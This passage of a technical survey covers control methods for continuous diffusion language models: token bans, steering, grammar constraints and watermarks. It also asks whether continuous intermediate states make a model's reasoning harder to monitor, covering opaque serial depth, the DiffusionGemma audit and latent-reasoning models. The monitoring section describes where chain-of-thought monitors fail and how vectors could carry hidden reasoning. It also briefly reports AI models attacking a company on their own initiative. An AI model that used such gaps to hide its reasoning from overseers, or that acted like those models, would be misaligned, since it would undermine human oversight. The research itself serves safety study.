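The simplest way to forbid "Paris" is to set its logit to minus infinity at the readout. The vectors are finished by then, so the program outputs the next-best token for the same vector, perhaps "Lyon". The result is "The capital is Lyon, on the Seine", but Lyon is neither the capital nor on the Seine. In ELF, Hu and colleagues compute logits only in the final pass, so this is the only ordinary token ban available. Designs that return to tokens sooner can limit such errors. CALM reads its own tokens after every group of four and Sigma after every block of 32, so later text can take the replacement into account.

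LangFlow, Plaid and Sigma also let a program ban a word from the distribution predicted at each step. If the denoiser gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "Lyon" 0.06 and "Nice" 0.04, banning "Paris" rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The average embedding no longer includes "Paris", so the vector moves toward "Lyon" and "Nice", and the predictions at other positions can change at the next step. With self-conditioning, the program also has to feed back the edited prediction, or the denoiser will still receive one that includes "Paris".

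For a single word and an ideal denoiser, adding a constant to a token's logit at every step has the same effect as in an ordinary language model. The constant changes only the model's preference, whereas logit temperature also changes the weight of the evidence from the noisy vector. In the earlier one-word example, where token B has a probability of 0.3, adding 2 to its logit makes 76% of runs end in B, as it would in an ordinary model. Banning a token means adding negative infinity to its logit.

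With two words, the method is no longer exact. If the model that writes "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal odds is banned from using "New", the first position always moves towards "Los", but the denoiser still computes the second position as if "New York" were possible. If the starting noise favours "York" strongly enough, the second position settles on "York" before the first position's move towards "Los" can shift it to "Angeles". With an ideal deterministic sampler, about one run in six ends in "Los York".

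Banning a token at each step also can't guarantee that it is absent from the output. If the embedding of "Paris" is halfway between those of "Lyon" and "Nice", an even average of the two permitted embeddings equals the forbidden one. The program must therefore also ban the token at the readout.

The third method pushes the vectors with a gradient. A classifier estimates from the noisy vectors the probability that the finished text will avoid the word, and the program moves the vectors in the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability. In the two-city example, this quantity is log P("Los" | z₁, z₂), and P depends only on the sum z₁ + z₂. The gradient is therefore the same at both positions, so it pushes the second word towards "Angeles" as strongly as it pushes the first towards "Los". With a perfect classifier and very small steps, every run would end in "Los Angeles". Real classifiers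 make mistakes, so some forbidden words would still appear in the text.

| Method | Is the token certain to be absent? | Does the surrounding text adapt? | Runs ending in "Los York" after a ban on "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at the readout | Yes | Only text generated afterwards | 50% |
| Ban at every step | Only with a ban at the readout too | Partly | About 17% |
| Gradient | No | Yes | 0%, with a perfect classifier |

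The percentages apply to this toy model. No published work seems to compare the three methods on a real continuous model. Where per-step distributions exist, banning the token at every step and again at the readout is probably the best default.

### Synonyms and split words

Banning one token leaves other spellings and descriptions available, as in an ordinary model. If "Paris" is banned, the readout may be especially likely to produce a variant such as "PARIS" if the two embeddings are close.

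Words split over several tokens are harder to control when a program picks all the tokens at once. Suppose "Paris" is banned and the tokenizer splits it into "Par" and "is". Banning either token everywhere would also remove harmless words. A left-to-right program can ban "is" just when it follows "Par", but a program that picks both tokens at once has to rule out the pair. If the first position has "Par" at 0.9 and "Ly" at 0.1, and the second has "is" at 0.8 and "on" at 0.2, the most probable pair once "Paris" is ruled out is "Paron", which isn't a word. It gets 0.18, while "Lyon" gets only 0.02.

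A developer can also check the finished text for every forbidden spelling and generate again if one appears. This works with any design, but it is slow when the model is very likely to produce the word. If 95% of answers contain "Paris", getting an acceptable one takes 20 runs on average. To exclude indirect references as well, such as "the City of Light", the developer needs a classifier that detects meaning, and any mistakes it makes will let forbidden text through or reject acceptable text.

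### Requiring words at known positions

Requiring a word is easier if the developer knows where it should go. The program sets the vectors at the word's positions to the embeddings of its tokens, keeps them fixed throughout denoising and copies the tokens into the output. Every other position can attend to them from the first step. Hu and colleagues handle prompts this way in ELF, placing the prompt's clean embeddings before the noisy ones in both training and generation.

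With a fixed embedding table, a program can do the same for a word in the middle of a text, although the model may need training on such cases to use the word well. ELF's contextual embeddings make this harder, because the right vector for "Paris" depends on neighbouring words that haven't been generated yet.

An autoregressive model can be forced to produce a given word at position 20, but it will choose the first 19 words without taking that word into account unless the prompt mentions it. This matters for infilling, where a model writes the text between a given beginning and end. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) tested infilling on short stories that lacked their middle sentence. Its continuous model, Diffusion-LM, scored 7.1 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference text. Two methods that adapt an ordinary left-to-right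 model without retraining scored 1.6 and 1.8. An autoregressive model trained specifically for infilling scored 6.7, and human judges found no significant difference between it and Diffusion-LM, but Diffusion-LM needed no special training for the task.

Neither approach handles a requirement such as "mention Paris somewhere", which leaves the position open. That takes a classifier or a search over positions.

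### Control by classifier gradients

Control was the main selling point of Diffusion-LM, a model with 80 million parameters. For most of their controls, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy vectors and left the language model unchanged. At each denoising step, they made three gradient updates to increase

λ log p(z_next | z) + log p(control | z_next)

The first term keeps the vectors close to what the model would have produced without the control, and the second rewards vectors that satisfy the control. Li and colleagues found the first term essential for fluent text.

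They tested the method mostly on restaurant descriptions, with 200 targets per control and 50 texts per target. The main competitor was FUDGE, which reweights an autoregressive model's next-token probabilities using a classifier that predicts whether the finished text will satisfy the control. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 separately for each control. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Control | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2, sampling | Fine-tuned GPT-2, beam search |
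|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a given fact | 69.9 | 81.2 | 72.5 | 89.9 |
| Follow a sequence of parts of speech | 27.0 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 93.0 |
| Match a syntax tree | 17.9 | 86.0 | 64.8 | 76.4 |
| Put a given type of phrase at a given place | 54.2 | 93.8 | 26.3 | 54.4 |
| Come within two words of a given length | 46.9 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100.0 |

(Diffusion-LM needed no classifier for length, and the scores for syntax trees are F1 scores, which measure partial matches.)

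Diffusion-LM did best on structure that spans the whole sentence. FUDGE writes from left to right, so one early mistake can make the target unreachable, and its classifier then gives every continuation a low score. Diffusion-LM could adjust the rest of the sentence. Li and colleagues also combined controls by adding the classifiers' log-probabilities. When they asked for a given fact and a given syntax tree together, Diffusion-LM scored 69.8% on the fact and 74.8% on the tree, compared with 61.7% and 15.4% for FUDGE, but its text was less fluent.

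Although these results are good for steering, nearly one text in five failed to mention the required fact, and that failure rate would be too high for enforcing a rule such as a ban. The texts were also short and came from a narrow domain. Even with only 200 denoising steps, Diffusion-LM took seven times as long as an autoregressive model to generate text.

### Steering with a reward

Diffusion-LM's classifiers had to work on vectors at every noise level, which ordinary text classifiers can't do. Flow maps remove this requirement. Because a flow map can jump from any noisy state straight to a predicted final text, a program can score that prediction with a model trained only on clean text. Lee and colleagues describe the update for their flow map language model as

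z_next = F(z) + λ ∇ r(G(z))

Here F is the usual step to the next noise level, G is the jump to the end, r is the reward and λ is the strength. Backpropagating the reward through the jump gives the direction in which to change the current vectors so that the final text scores better. Lee and colleagues proved that discrete diffusion has no general counterpart to this jump for individual texts, so steering it in the same way would require a classifier trained on partly noised text. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman lists easier reward-based steering and fine-tuning among the reasons for renewed interest in continuous models.

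Reward steering usually aims for a distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(β r(x)), where β sets the strength. This makes low-reward texts rarer but never impossible. Suppose 95% of answers contain "Paris" and the reward is −1 for those and 0 for the rest. At β = 5, ideal steering would still leave "Paris" in 11% of answers. At β = 10, the share would be about 0.1%.

The reward also has to measure the right thing, because steering harder toward a poor one can do harm. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Lee and colleagues' released model, with texts of 128 tokens generated in 8 steps. The true target was low perplexity under Qwen2.5-1.5B, which the steering program couldn't use. It used four scores that take less compute: two from BERT-type models, one for grammatical acceptability and one for variety of words. Sargood and colleagues learned how to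 combine the four from either 256 scored texts or 256 rankings of eight texts each.

At a low steering strength, the learned combinations came closer to the target distribution than the best single score did. When Sargood and colleagues increased the strength with the single score, two measures became worse than with no steering: the match to the target's range of perplexities and a penalty for lost diversity. Strong steering with the learned combination also eventually moved the texts further from the target in meaning than the unsteered ones were. This is direct evidence that reward steering works on a continuous language model, but it concerns the general quality of text and doesn't show how reliably a reward could enforce or exclude particular content.

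### Grammar constraints

Software that calls another program often needs output in a strict format, such as JSON, where one wrong bracket makes the whole text unusable. A left-to-right model can guarantee valid syntax by masking, at each step, the tokens that would break the grammar.

A parallel readout can't rely on this, because tokens that are each valid somewhere may not fit together. Suppose the output is a word in brackets, and both round and square brackets are permitted:

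| | Round | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bracket | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Closing bracket | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The most likely opening bracket is round and the most likely closing bracket is square, so choosing each separately gives a mismatched pair. The program has to compare whole sequences, because all four brackets are valid in some output and masking single tokens therefore can't prevent the mismatch. The round pair has a probability of 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 and the square pair 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, so the program chooses the round pair. If it samples instead, it picks the round pair with probability 0.27/0.49, or 55%.

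A program can avoid listing every sequence, which is impossible for longer texts, by moving through the positions while keeping track of the grammar's state, such as "a round bracket is open". For each state, it needs only the best sequence that leads there, or the total probability of all such sequences if it is sampling. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) does this at every step of discrete diffusion, for any grammar with a finite number of states. On a function-calling test, the method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% when the program took the most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled. It added less than 5% to the running time.

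Nested formats are harder because the number of states grows quickly. An alternative is to propose tokens one by one and reject any that leave no valid way to finish, as in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025). *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) explains that, to check a proposed closing bracket, the program looks for any text that both fits the pattern so far and obeys the grammar. Dang and Ermon object that such methods may run out of attempts before they find a valid output.

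*DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the exact search but stores the open brackets and the fields already written separately from the grammar's states. JSON fields can come in any order, so with 10 required fields, a finite-state method needs at least 2^10, or 1,024, states to track which ones the text already contains. Earlier exact methods avoided this by imposing a fixed order. On 2,495 function-calling tasks, allowing any order instead raised the accuracy of DiffusionGemma from 37.3% to 81.6%, and that of LLaDA2.2, another discrete model, from 72.7% to 81.6%. All outputs had valid syntax in both cases, so about 18% of the final answers were well formed but wrong.

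All of these results come from discrete diffusion. The same search could run on a continuous model's readout and would guarantee valid syntax, but its choice between valid outputs might be almost arbitrary. Suppose the finished vectors clearly represent a mismatched pair, with a probability of 0.99 for the round opening bracket and 0.98 for the square closing one. The round pair then has a probability of 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.020 and the square pair 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.010, so the search would pick the round pair only because the closing vector was slightly less clear.

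Models with per-step distributions could apply the constraint earlier. Dang and Ermon's method also computes the probability of each token given that the whole sequence is valid. In the first bracket example, this raises the probability of the round closing bracket from 0.45 to 0.55. A program could average the embeddings using these corrected probabilities, so that both vectors move towards the same kind of bracket before either is final. This approach seems to be untested. Classifier gradients can't replace such a search because, as Cao and colleagues point out, they can't guarantee valid syntax.

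### Watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with a secret key detect machine-generated text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the common red-green method in 2023. A program uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, then adds a constant δ to every green logit before sampling. If green tokens have half of the probability, a δ of 2 raises their share to 88%. The detector repeats the division for each token and counts the green ones. 200 tokens of ordinary text would include about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7, so a count of 150 would be overwhelming evidence of a watermark.

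The method needs uncertainty between tokens, and a continuous model's readout has very little. If a red token has a probability of 0.999, a δ of 2 raises the green share only from 0.1% to 0.7%. A readout that takes the top token changes its choice only where the margin is smaller than δ. If the margin is that small for 10 tokens out of 200, about half of those 10 would have been green anyway, so the expected green count rises from 100 to 105, a difference too small for a detector to distinguish from chance.

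Discrete diffusion has enough uncertainty for a watermark, but the program often fills in a token before its neighbours exist, so it can't work out which tokens are green (the ones the watermark favours). *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) solves this by averaging over the possible neighbours. If the previous token is "tea" with probability 0.6 and a candidate is green only after "tea", the candidate's logit rises by 0.6δ, where δ is the boost for a token known to be green. A second term favours tokens that are likely to make the next token green. The detector is the same as for ordinary models.

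They tested this on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with responses averaging 275 and 213 tokens respectively. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found 99% of the watermarked texts from both models. When they marked only the tokens whose context already existed, it found 63% for LLaDA and 49% for Dream. The main drawback was a loss of accuracy for LLaDA, from 59.4% to 56.0% over six benchmarks, while Dream's accuracy hardly changed. The watermark survived random changes to up to about 30% of the words, but paraphrasing and translating the text back and forth weakened it considerably.

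A watermark in the meaning should survive rewording better. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into short regions and uses the key to choose a secret direction for each one in the space of a sentence encoder. At each step, it tries several ways of filling in some tokens, temporarily completes the region for each, and keeps the option whose completed region has a meaning furthest in that direction. In tests against four other watermarks, using four masked models, three datasets and four kinds of rewriting, DenMark had the best detection rates in 46 of the 48 combinations. The trial completions require extra computation.

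The published watermarking tests seem to cover only discrete models. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the field as just beginning, and the studies it lists all use masked models. For LangFlow or Sigma, the averaged red-green bias would be a natural first try, because it adds a constant at every step and so influences the model's preference while the token can still change. DenMark's score depends on a finished passage, so a flow map could supply a gradient for it by jumping to the end of generation. ELF could not use the per-step bias, and it could use the jump only if it were distilled into a flow map.

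Another option, borrowed from image generators, is to hide the signal in the starting noise. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) explains that the detector runs the diffusion process backwards from the finished image to estimate the noise and look for the pattern. A deterministic text sampler can also run backwards, but converting vectors to tokens discards most of what the detector would need. In the one-word example, every starting value below −0.52 produces token B, so a detector that sees B can tell only that the noise was below −0.52. A long text might still preserve enough of the pattern, though the detector would need access to the model and probably the prompt.

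## Do continuous intermediate states make a model's reasoning harder to monitor?

Continuous intermediate states let a model do more work between readable points, which should make its reasoning harder to monitor. How much harder depends on whether people can translate the vectors into words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2026) is the most detailed test of this. It audited a discrete diffusion model that also passes continuous vectors between its denoising steps, and found the model about as easy to monitor as a matching autoregressive model. However, DiffusionGemma's vectors are mixtures of token embeddings, so the result may not extend to ELF or to models that reason in their own hidden states.

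### Why monitors read the reasoning

A monitor, usually another language model, can read a model's written chain of thought and flag signs of cheating or misuse that the answer alone wouldn't show. Investigators also read chains of thought after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

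Written reasoning does not always faithfully describe what the network computed. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that monitors who rely on it will miss some misbehaviour, and they warn that developers' decisions could make it less useful. The best reason to rely on it anyway is that a transformer has to use text for any calculation with more consecutive steps than one pass can hold. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the model can get a result from the top layer back to the bottom only by writing a token and reading it in the next pass.

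### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a state people can interpret. To measure it, they break the network into elementary operations with at most two inputs and count how many must happen one after another. Parallel work adds little to the depth. Adding eight numbers counts as three operations, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last two. Adding 4,096 numbers counts as 12.

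Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so researchers calculate an upper limit from the network as built. For Gemma 3 27B, an autoregressive model from Google, the limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the maximum of 131,072 tokens, the limit is 11,662. The depth stays within this limit however long the model reasons, because every token is readable and restarts the count. If the model instead fed back an unreadable vector 1,000 times before writing a token, the depth would be about 1,000 times as large.

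The answer depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging this either by testing whether an observer can use the state to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by looking at how training shaped the state. A state trained to imitate human text will probably mean roughly what a human reader would take it to mean.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the training-based criterion into a set of rules. A state counts as readable only if it consists of tokens that got their meaning from pretraining and developers haven't since changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. Developers can apply these rules before they train a model. Under them, the masked models LLaDA and Dream have low opaque serial depth, while Plaid and DiffusionGemma have high depth.

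Depth measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows, which may be more than a model does. Ordinary models can also become harder to monitor with little change in depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models with lower perplexity can solve more without a written chain of thought, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. A blog post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence of the link with perplexity.

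These causes are hard to separate in OpenAI's Astra model. Kahn reported that part of the model uses a looped transformer, which runs some layers repeatedly before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that Astra's computational depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. They consider greater depth a plausible contributor, but the cause is unclear.

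### What passes between DiffusionGemma's steps

Google adapted DiffusionGemma from the architecture of Gemma 4 26B, an autoregressive model. DiffusionGemma generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases. Each canvas starts as random tokens. At every step, the network reads the prompt and the whole canvas and computes a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each position. It then passes a new canvas of tokens and one self-conditioning vector per position to the next step. As in CDCD, each vector is a probability-weighted average of the token embeddings.

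To update the canvas, the program draws a candidate token at every position and keeps those where the network is confident. It accepts positions from lowest entropy to highest, as long as the entropies of the accepted positions, excluding the largest, add up to no more than 0.1. If four positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.9, the program accepts the first three, because the two smallest entropies add up to 0.05, but not the fourth, which would raise the sum to 0.11. The program fills the remaining positions with random tokens, and any position can still change at the next step. After at most 48 steps, it adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts the next one.

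Anyone can read the tokens on the canvas, so the depth depends on whether the vectors are readable too. The table gives upper limits for a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable vectors | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable vectors, 12 to 16 steps | about 160,000 to 210,000 | 8 to 10 |
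| DiffusionGemma, unreadable vectors, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

Engels and colleagues calculated the depth for the worst case of 48 steps. The program usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, when the predictions have settled. The row for those runs is calculated from the other figures, which imply that each extra step adds 12,435 to the depth. Even at 12 to 16 steps, the depth would be much greater than Gemma 4's.

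The ratios are rough because the software that calculated the depths counts the sorting of tokens among the model's specialised subnetworks, even though this sorting is done only for efficiency. This helps explain why Gemma 4 26B appears deeper than the larger Gemma 4 31B, at 13,750.

### Restricting the vectors to a few tokens

A vector that averages over the whole vocabulary could carry far more information than a reader can interpret. Engels and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma needs that information by removing most of it. At every step and position, they kept only the eight most probable tokens or, in a separate experiment, only those with a probability above 0.03. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

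Suppose a position has "tea" at 0.60, "coffee" at 0.25 and "milk" at 0.05, with no other token above 0.02. With the threshold of 0.03, those three keep their probabilities. The other 0.10 no longer favours any token, so the model can't use it to pass on a hidden message.

They then ran the restricted model on coding tasks, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. With either restriction, it performed as well as the unmodified model, though stricter restrictions tended to lower performance. DiffusionGemma therefore seems to need only a short list of candidates at each position, at least for tasks like these. This result is an average, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether the restriction hurts performance on particular kinds of problems.

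A short list of tokens could still be a code with a different meaning. Engels and colleagues therefore compared the candidates with the finished text for 800 real user prompts, with up to 1,024 tokens per response and all 48 steps. They counted a candidate as explained if it matched the final token at its own position or at one of the ten positions on either side. They also accepted similar tokens, defined as the 50 nearest neighbours of any of these final tokens in an embedding table.

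More than 85% of the tokens with a probability above 0.03 were explained, even at the first steps. The eight most probable tokens were much harder to explain, especially late in the run. By then the model usually gives almost all the probability to one token, so the other seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues can't rule out that some carry hidden reasoning.

The threshold of 0.03 is the more convincing restriction because it preserves performance and leaves few unexplained tokens. The share of explained tokens may still be somewhat inflated, because common words and punctuation marks would match a token within ten positions in almost any text, whether or not the model was guessing at that text.

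Despite this evidence, Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as having high depth. Their rules treat an average of several embeddings as an input with no clear counterpart in natural language. They consider the audit worthwhile, but they doubt that such analysis can fully replace readable reasoning and expect such analysis to work less well as models grow.

The disagreement is mostly about when to judge whether a model's vectors are readable. A test on a trained model can show that they are, but developers have to repeat it whenever they change the training. Rules based on the design can be applied before training, but they class all such vectors as opaque, including those that later prove easy to read. Engels and colleagues share some of the concern about opacity, warning that a large amount of reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the vectors much harder to read.

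### How monitors performed

The audit also tested monitorability directly, using tests that OpenAI researchers had published. Some tests add a hint to a multiple-choice question, then check whether the model's answer changes and whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence. Others use problems that can only be solved with certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can find one of those theorems in the reasoning. The score multiplies the share of relevant cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

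DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores when the monitor read the whole response, including the chain of thought. This is direct evidence that the written reasoning remains useful, but the evidence covers only part of what a monitor must do.

Engels and colleagues could compare the models on only six of the 12 datasets. On five others, at least one model did not respond enough to the change in the prompt. On the remaining one, which tests whether a model lies about having read a missing chart, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The excluded datasets include both tests of deliberate deception, so the comparison shows little about whether a monitor would catch a model that was trying to hide something.

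The responses also spanned many canvases. Each canvas becomes fixed text before the next one starts, so from one canvas to the next, DiffusionGemma reasons left to right like an ordinary model. Reasoning that fits within a single canvas might be harder to monitor, and future models may have larger canvases.

DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test. This probably made it harder to monitor, because earlier work had found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor. Engels and colleagues could not correct for the difference because developers cannot set the length of either model's reasoning.

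### What the final text leaves out

Even if every intermediate token is readable, the finished text may not show how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues looked for such cases by recording the most probable tokens at each step.

In one test, DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told to give its answer before its reasoning. An autoregressive model would have to write a number before any working. DiffusionGemma's top prediction at step 4 was 9, which is wrong. Over the next three steps, it filled in the square roots further down the canvas and then changed the answer to 8. The finished text looks like an answer with a justification added afterwards, although the model worked out the justification before settling on 8.

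Conversely, the model sometimes locks in an early wrong answer, especially if a correction would shift all the following tokens by one position. In August 2026, a follow-up study on the same model tested when the written reasoning affects the answer by replacing part of the reasoning with random tokens. On easy problems, the answer tended to stay the same, and it had usually settled before the reasoning did. On harder problems, the answer tended to depend on the reasoning and to settle after it. A monitor that sees only the final text can't tell whether the answer settled before or after the reasoning.

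Some of a model's uncertainty is about where a word will go. When Engels and colleagues asked for a function that classifies sequences of brackets, the model gave the word "bracket" some probability across a stretch of positions before settling on the right ones, a pattern that a reader can easily follow.

Whole sequences can also overlap, which is harder to follow. At step 3 of the square-number problem, the canvas held a roughly even mixture of two versions of the response. One had a two-digit answer, most probably 12, and the other had a single digit, so every later word was one position further along in the two-digit version. The list of candidates at each position includes both versions but doesn't show which candidates belong together, as with "New York" and "Los Angeles". Engels and colleagues found this overlap only in choices about spacing. They looked for a mixture of two responses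 with clearly different meanings but found no convincing example.

The finished text can also omit a step that the answer depends on. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which each term is the sum of the previous two, and told it to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. The sequence 5, 8, 13, 21 becomes 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, but calculating 21 still requires the number 13. The model often solved the task by first writing the 3, using it to calculate the later terms, and replacing it with "Gold" once those terms had settled.

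Here the prompt explains what "Gold" stands for, so the missing digit is harmless, but the same process could remove something that a monitor needs. The intermediate 3 was readable only to someone who had recorded the steps. Monitoring those records would take a lot of computation, because the monitor would have to read the candidates for every position at every step. Engels and colleagues suggest that this extra information might even make diffusion models easier to monitor than autoregressive ones, but they haven't tested whether it would improve monitoring.

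### When lower-ranked tokens matter

The August follow-up also looked into why stricter restrictions had reduced accuracy. It found that with restricted vectors, the model often repeated the same token until it ran out of space, without ever giving an answer. This is a different explanation from the model needing the lower-ranked tokens for its reasoning, in which case a monitor would have to track them too.

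A gentler sampler prevented most of these loops. The researchers doubled the maximum number of steps to 96, raised the temperature range from 0.8–0.4 to 1.0–0.5, and lowered the entropy limit from 0.1 to 0.02. In the example with four positions, the lower limit would accept only two tokens instead of three, so the model would commit to tokens more slowly. With these settings, the model performed well even when each vector contained only the most probable token, so the earlier sampler had caused most of the loss of accuracy. The extra steps take more computation and give the model more chances to pass information through the readable canvas.

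The researchers then searched for tasks in which the model does use lower-ranked tokens. They asked it to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It usually chose G and J. Partway through a run, they added some probability to H at the first position while keeping G the most likely. One step later, the top prediction at the second position changed from J to K, so the model had applied the shift to a letter that was not its top choice.

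It could also do this for several letters at once. When the researchers added probability to several alternative letters, the corresponding answers all gained probability more often than expected by chance. The effect seems limited to simple operations, since they found nothing significant when the task was to multiply or take an absolute value. They suggest that the network can shift letters with a linear operation, which would automatically turn a mixture of letters into a mixture of answers.

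These experiments show what the model does after someone edits its vectors. To test whether it also uses lower-ranked tokens without such edits, the researchers asked it for a sentence whose words read the same in both directions. For the first few steps, the leading candidate was "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which does not read the same backwards. "All for one and one for all" started with almost no probability but gained steadily and became the leading candidate. When the researchers removed its tokens from the vectors partway through, it no longer took the lead.

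Lower-ranked tokens can therefore change the result, and a monitor that records only the top token would miss how they do so. In both tasks, though, the vectors held only alternative letters or words. The researchers found no case in which DiffusionGemma used its vectors for a complex calculation that they couldn't read.

### Whether tools built for Gemma still work

The follow-up tested whether three other methods for looking inside a model still work after the change to diffusion. They might have failed, because the activations of Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma became less similar from layer to layer when the two models were given the same inputs. Both the additional training and the switch to bidirectional attention contributed to the difference.

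The researchers trained probes on Gemma 4 to detect 56 concepts, such as whether a headline is clickbait, then applied them to DiffusionGemma without retraining. The probes largely kept their accuracy. New probes trained on DiffusionGemma, with attention in both directions, did slightly better than Gemma's own, although DiffusionGemma's longer training may explain the difference.

Steering directions also largely transferred from Gemma to DiffusionGemma. The researchers computed each direction by taking Gemma's average activations on texts that express a concept, such as happiness, and subtracting its average activations on contrasting texts. They then added the direction to DiffusionGemma's activations in one run and subtracted it in another. A blinded judge had to identify which of the two outputs was steered towards the concept. The steering worked with directions from either model.

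They also tested the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in a middle layer will affect the final layer on average and converts the result into likely tokens. A lens fitted on one model mostly worked on the other. For instance, it could reveal a rhyme one line in advance when the models wrote poetry. In DiffusionGemma, it sometimes also detected a concept at a position before the word that triggered it, because information can flow from later positions to earlier ones.

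These results make sense because the model inherited most of its internal organisation from Gemma. Sigma also started from the weights of an autoregressive model, so existing probes and steering directions may well work on it. Researchers would have to build new ones for a model trained from scratch. Even probes that transfer don't guarantee good monitoring, because they detect only the concepts that someone thought to look for.

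### Models that reason in hidden states

Latent-reasoning models are a harder case because they replace written reasoning steps with vectors that need not correspond to any tokens. Two well-known examples are Coconut, from Meta, and CODI. After reading the question, they run the network several times, and each time they feed the final hidden state back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) expresses this as

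e_next = g(h)

where h is the hidden state and g is either a small network, as in CODI, or nothing at all, as in Coconut. No softmax or embedding table is involved. DiffusionGemma's vectors are always averages of token embeddings, so they have at least one natural reading as a list of candidates. A hidden state can be any vector that the following steps find useful.

Training does little to make the intermediate vectors readable. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that no part of the training objective supervises them directly. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), the vectors can become nearly identical and lose their distinct meanings as the number of latent steps increases. That paper describes a remedy called SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder during training to tie each vector to a written step.

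People can read a surprising amount of the reasoning in small models of this kind. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with six latent vectors each. They stopped the latent reasoning early to test whether the vectors mattered. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent vectors at all. The models' advantage on these puzzles seems to come from how they were trained, although earlier work had credited the vectors with searching many paths at once.

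Arithmetic problems did require the vectors. To read them, Dilgren and Wiegreffe multiplied each vector by the model's output matrix, a method called the logit lens, and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, a girl solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the results a person would write down at each step.

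They then automated the search for complete solutions. The table shows how often a correct chain of steps appeared in the vectors when the model's answer was right:

| Numbers the search could use | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| From the vectors and the question | 93% | 65% to 71% |
| From the vectors only | 65% | 8% to 17% |

The three other models mostly stored results, such as 30, without the numbers used to calculate them. The method found random solutions from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so it does not find just any solution it searches for. When the model's answer was wrong, the method still found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases, though a wrong one was usually encoded more strongly.

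A monitor doesn't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed another method that proposes possible steps and tests them by changing the question. If the girl solves six crosswords instead of three, the vector that stood for 30 should now stand for 60. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method confirmed a solution for 93% of right answers when one of three such changes had to work, and for 67% when all three had to. On the larger Llama model, Coconut's rate was up to 49 percentage points lower.

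The method worked least well on wrong answers, where its success rate for Coconut on GPT-2 was up to 62 points lower than on correct ones. This is a problem for monitoring because people most need an explanation when a model goes wrong. But failure to find a readable solution could itself be a warning sign. Finding steps with either search doesn't prove that the model used them.

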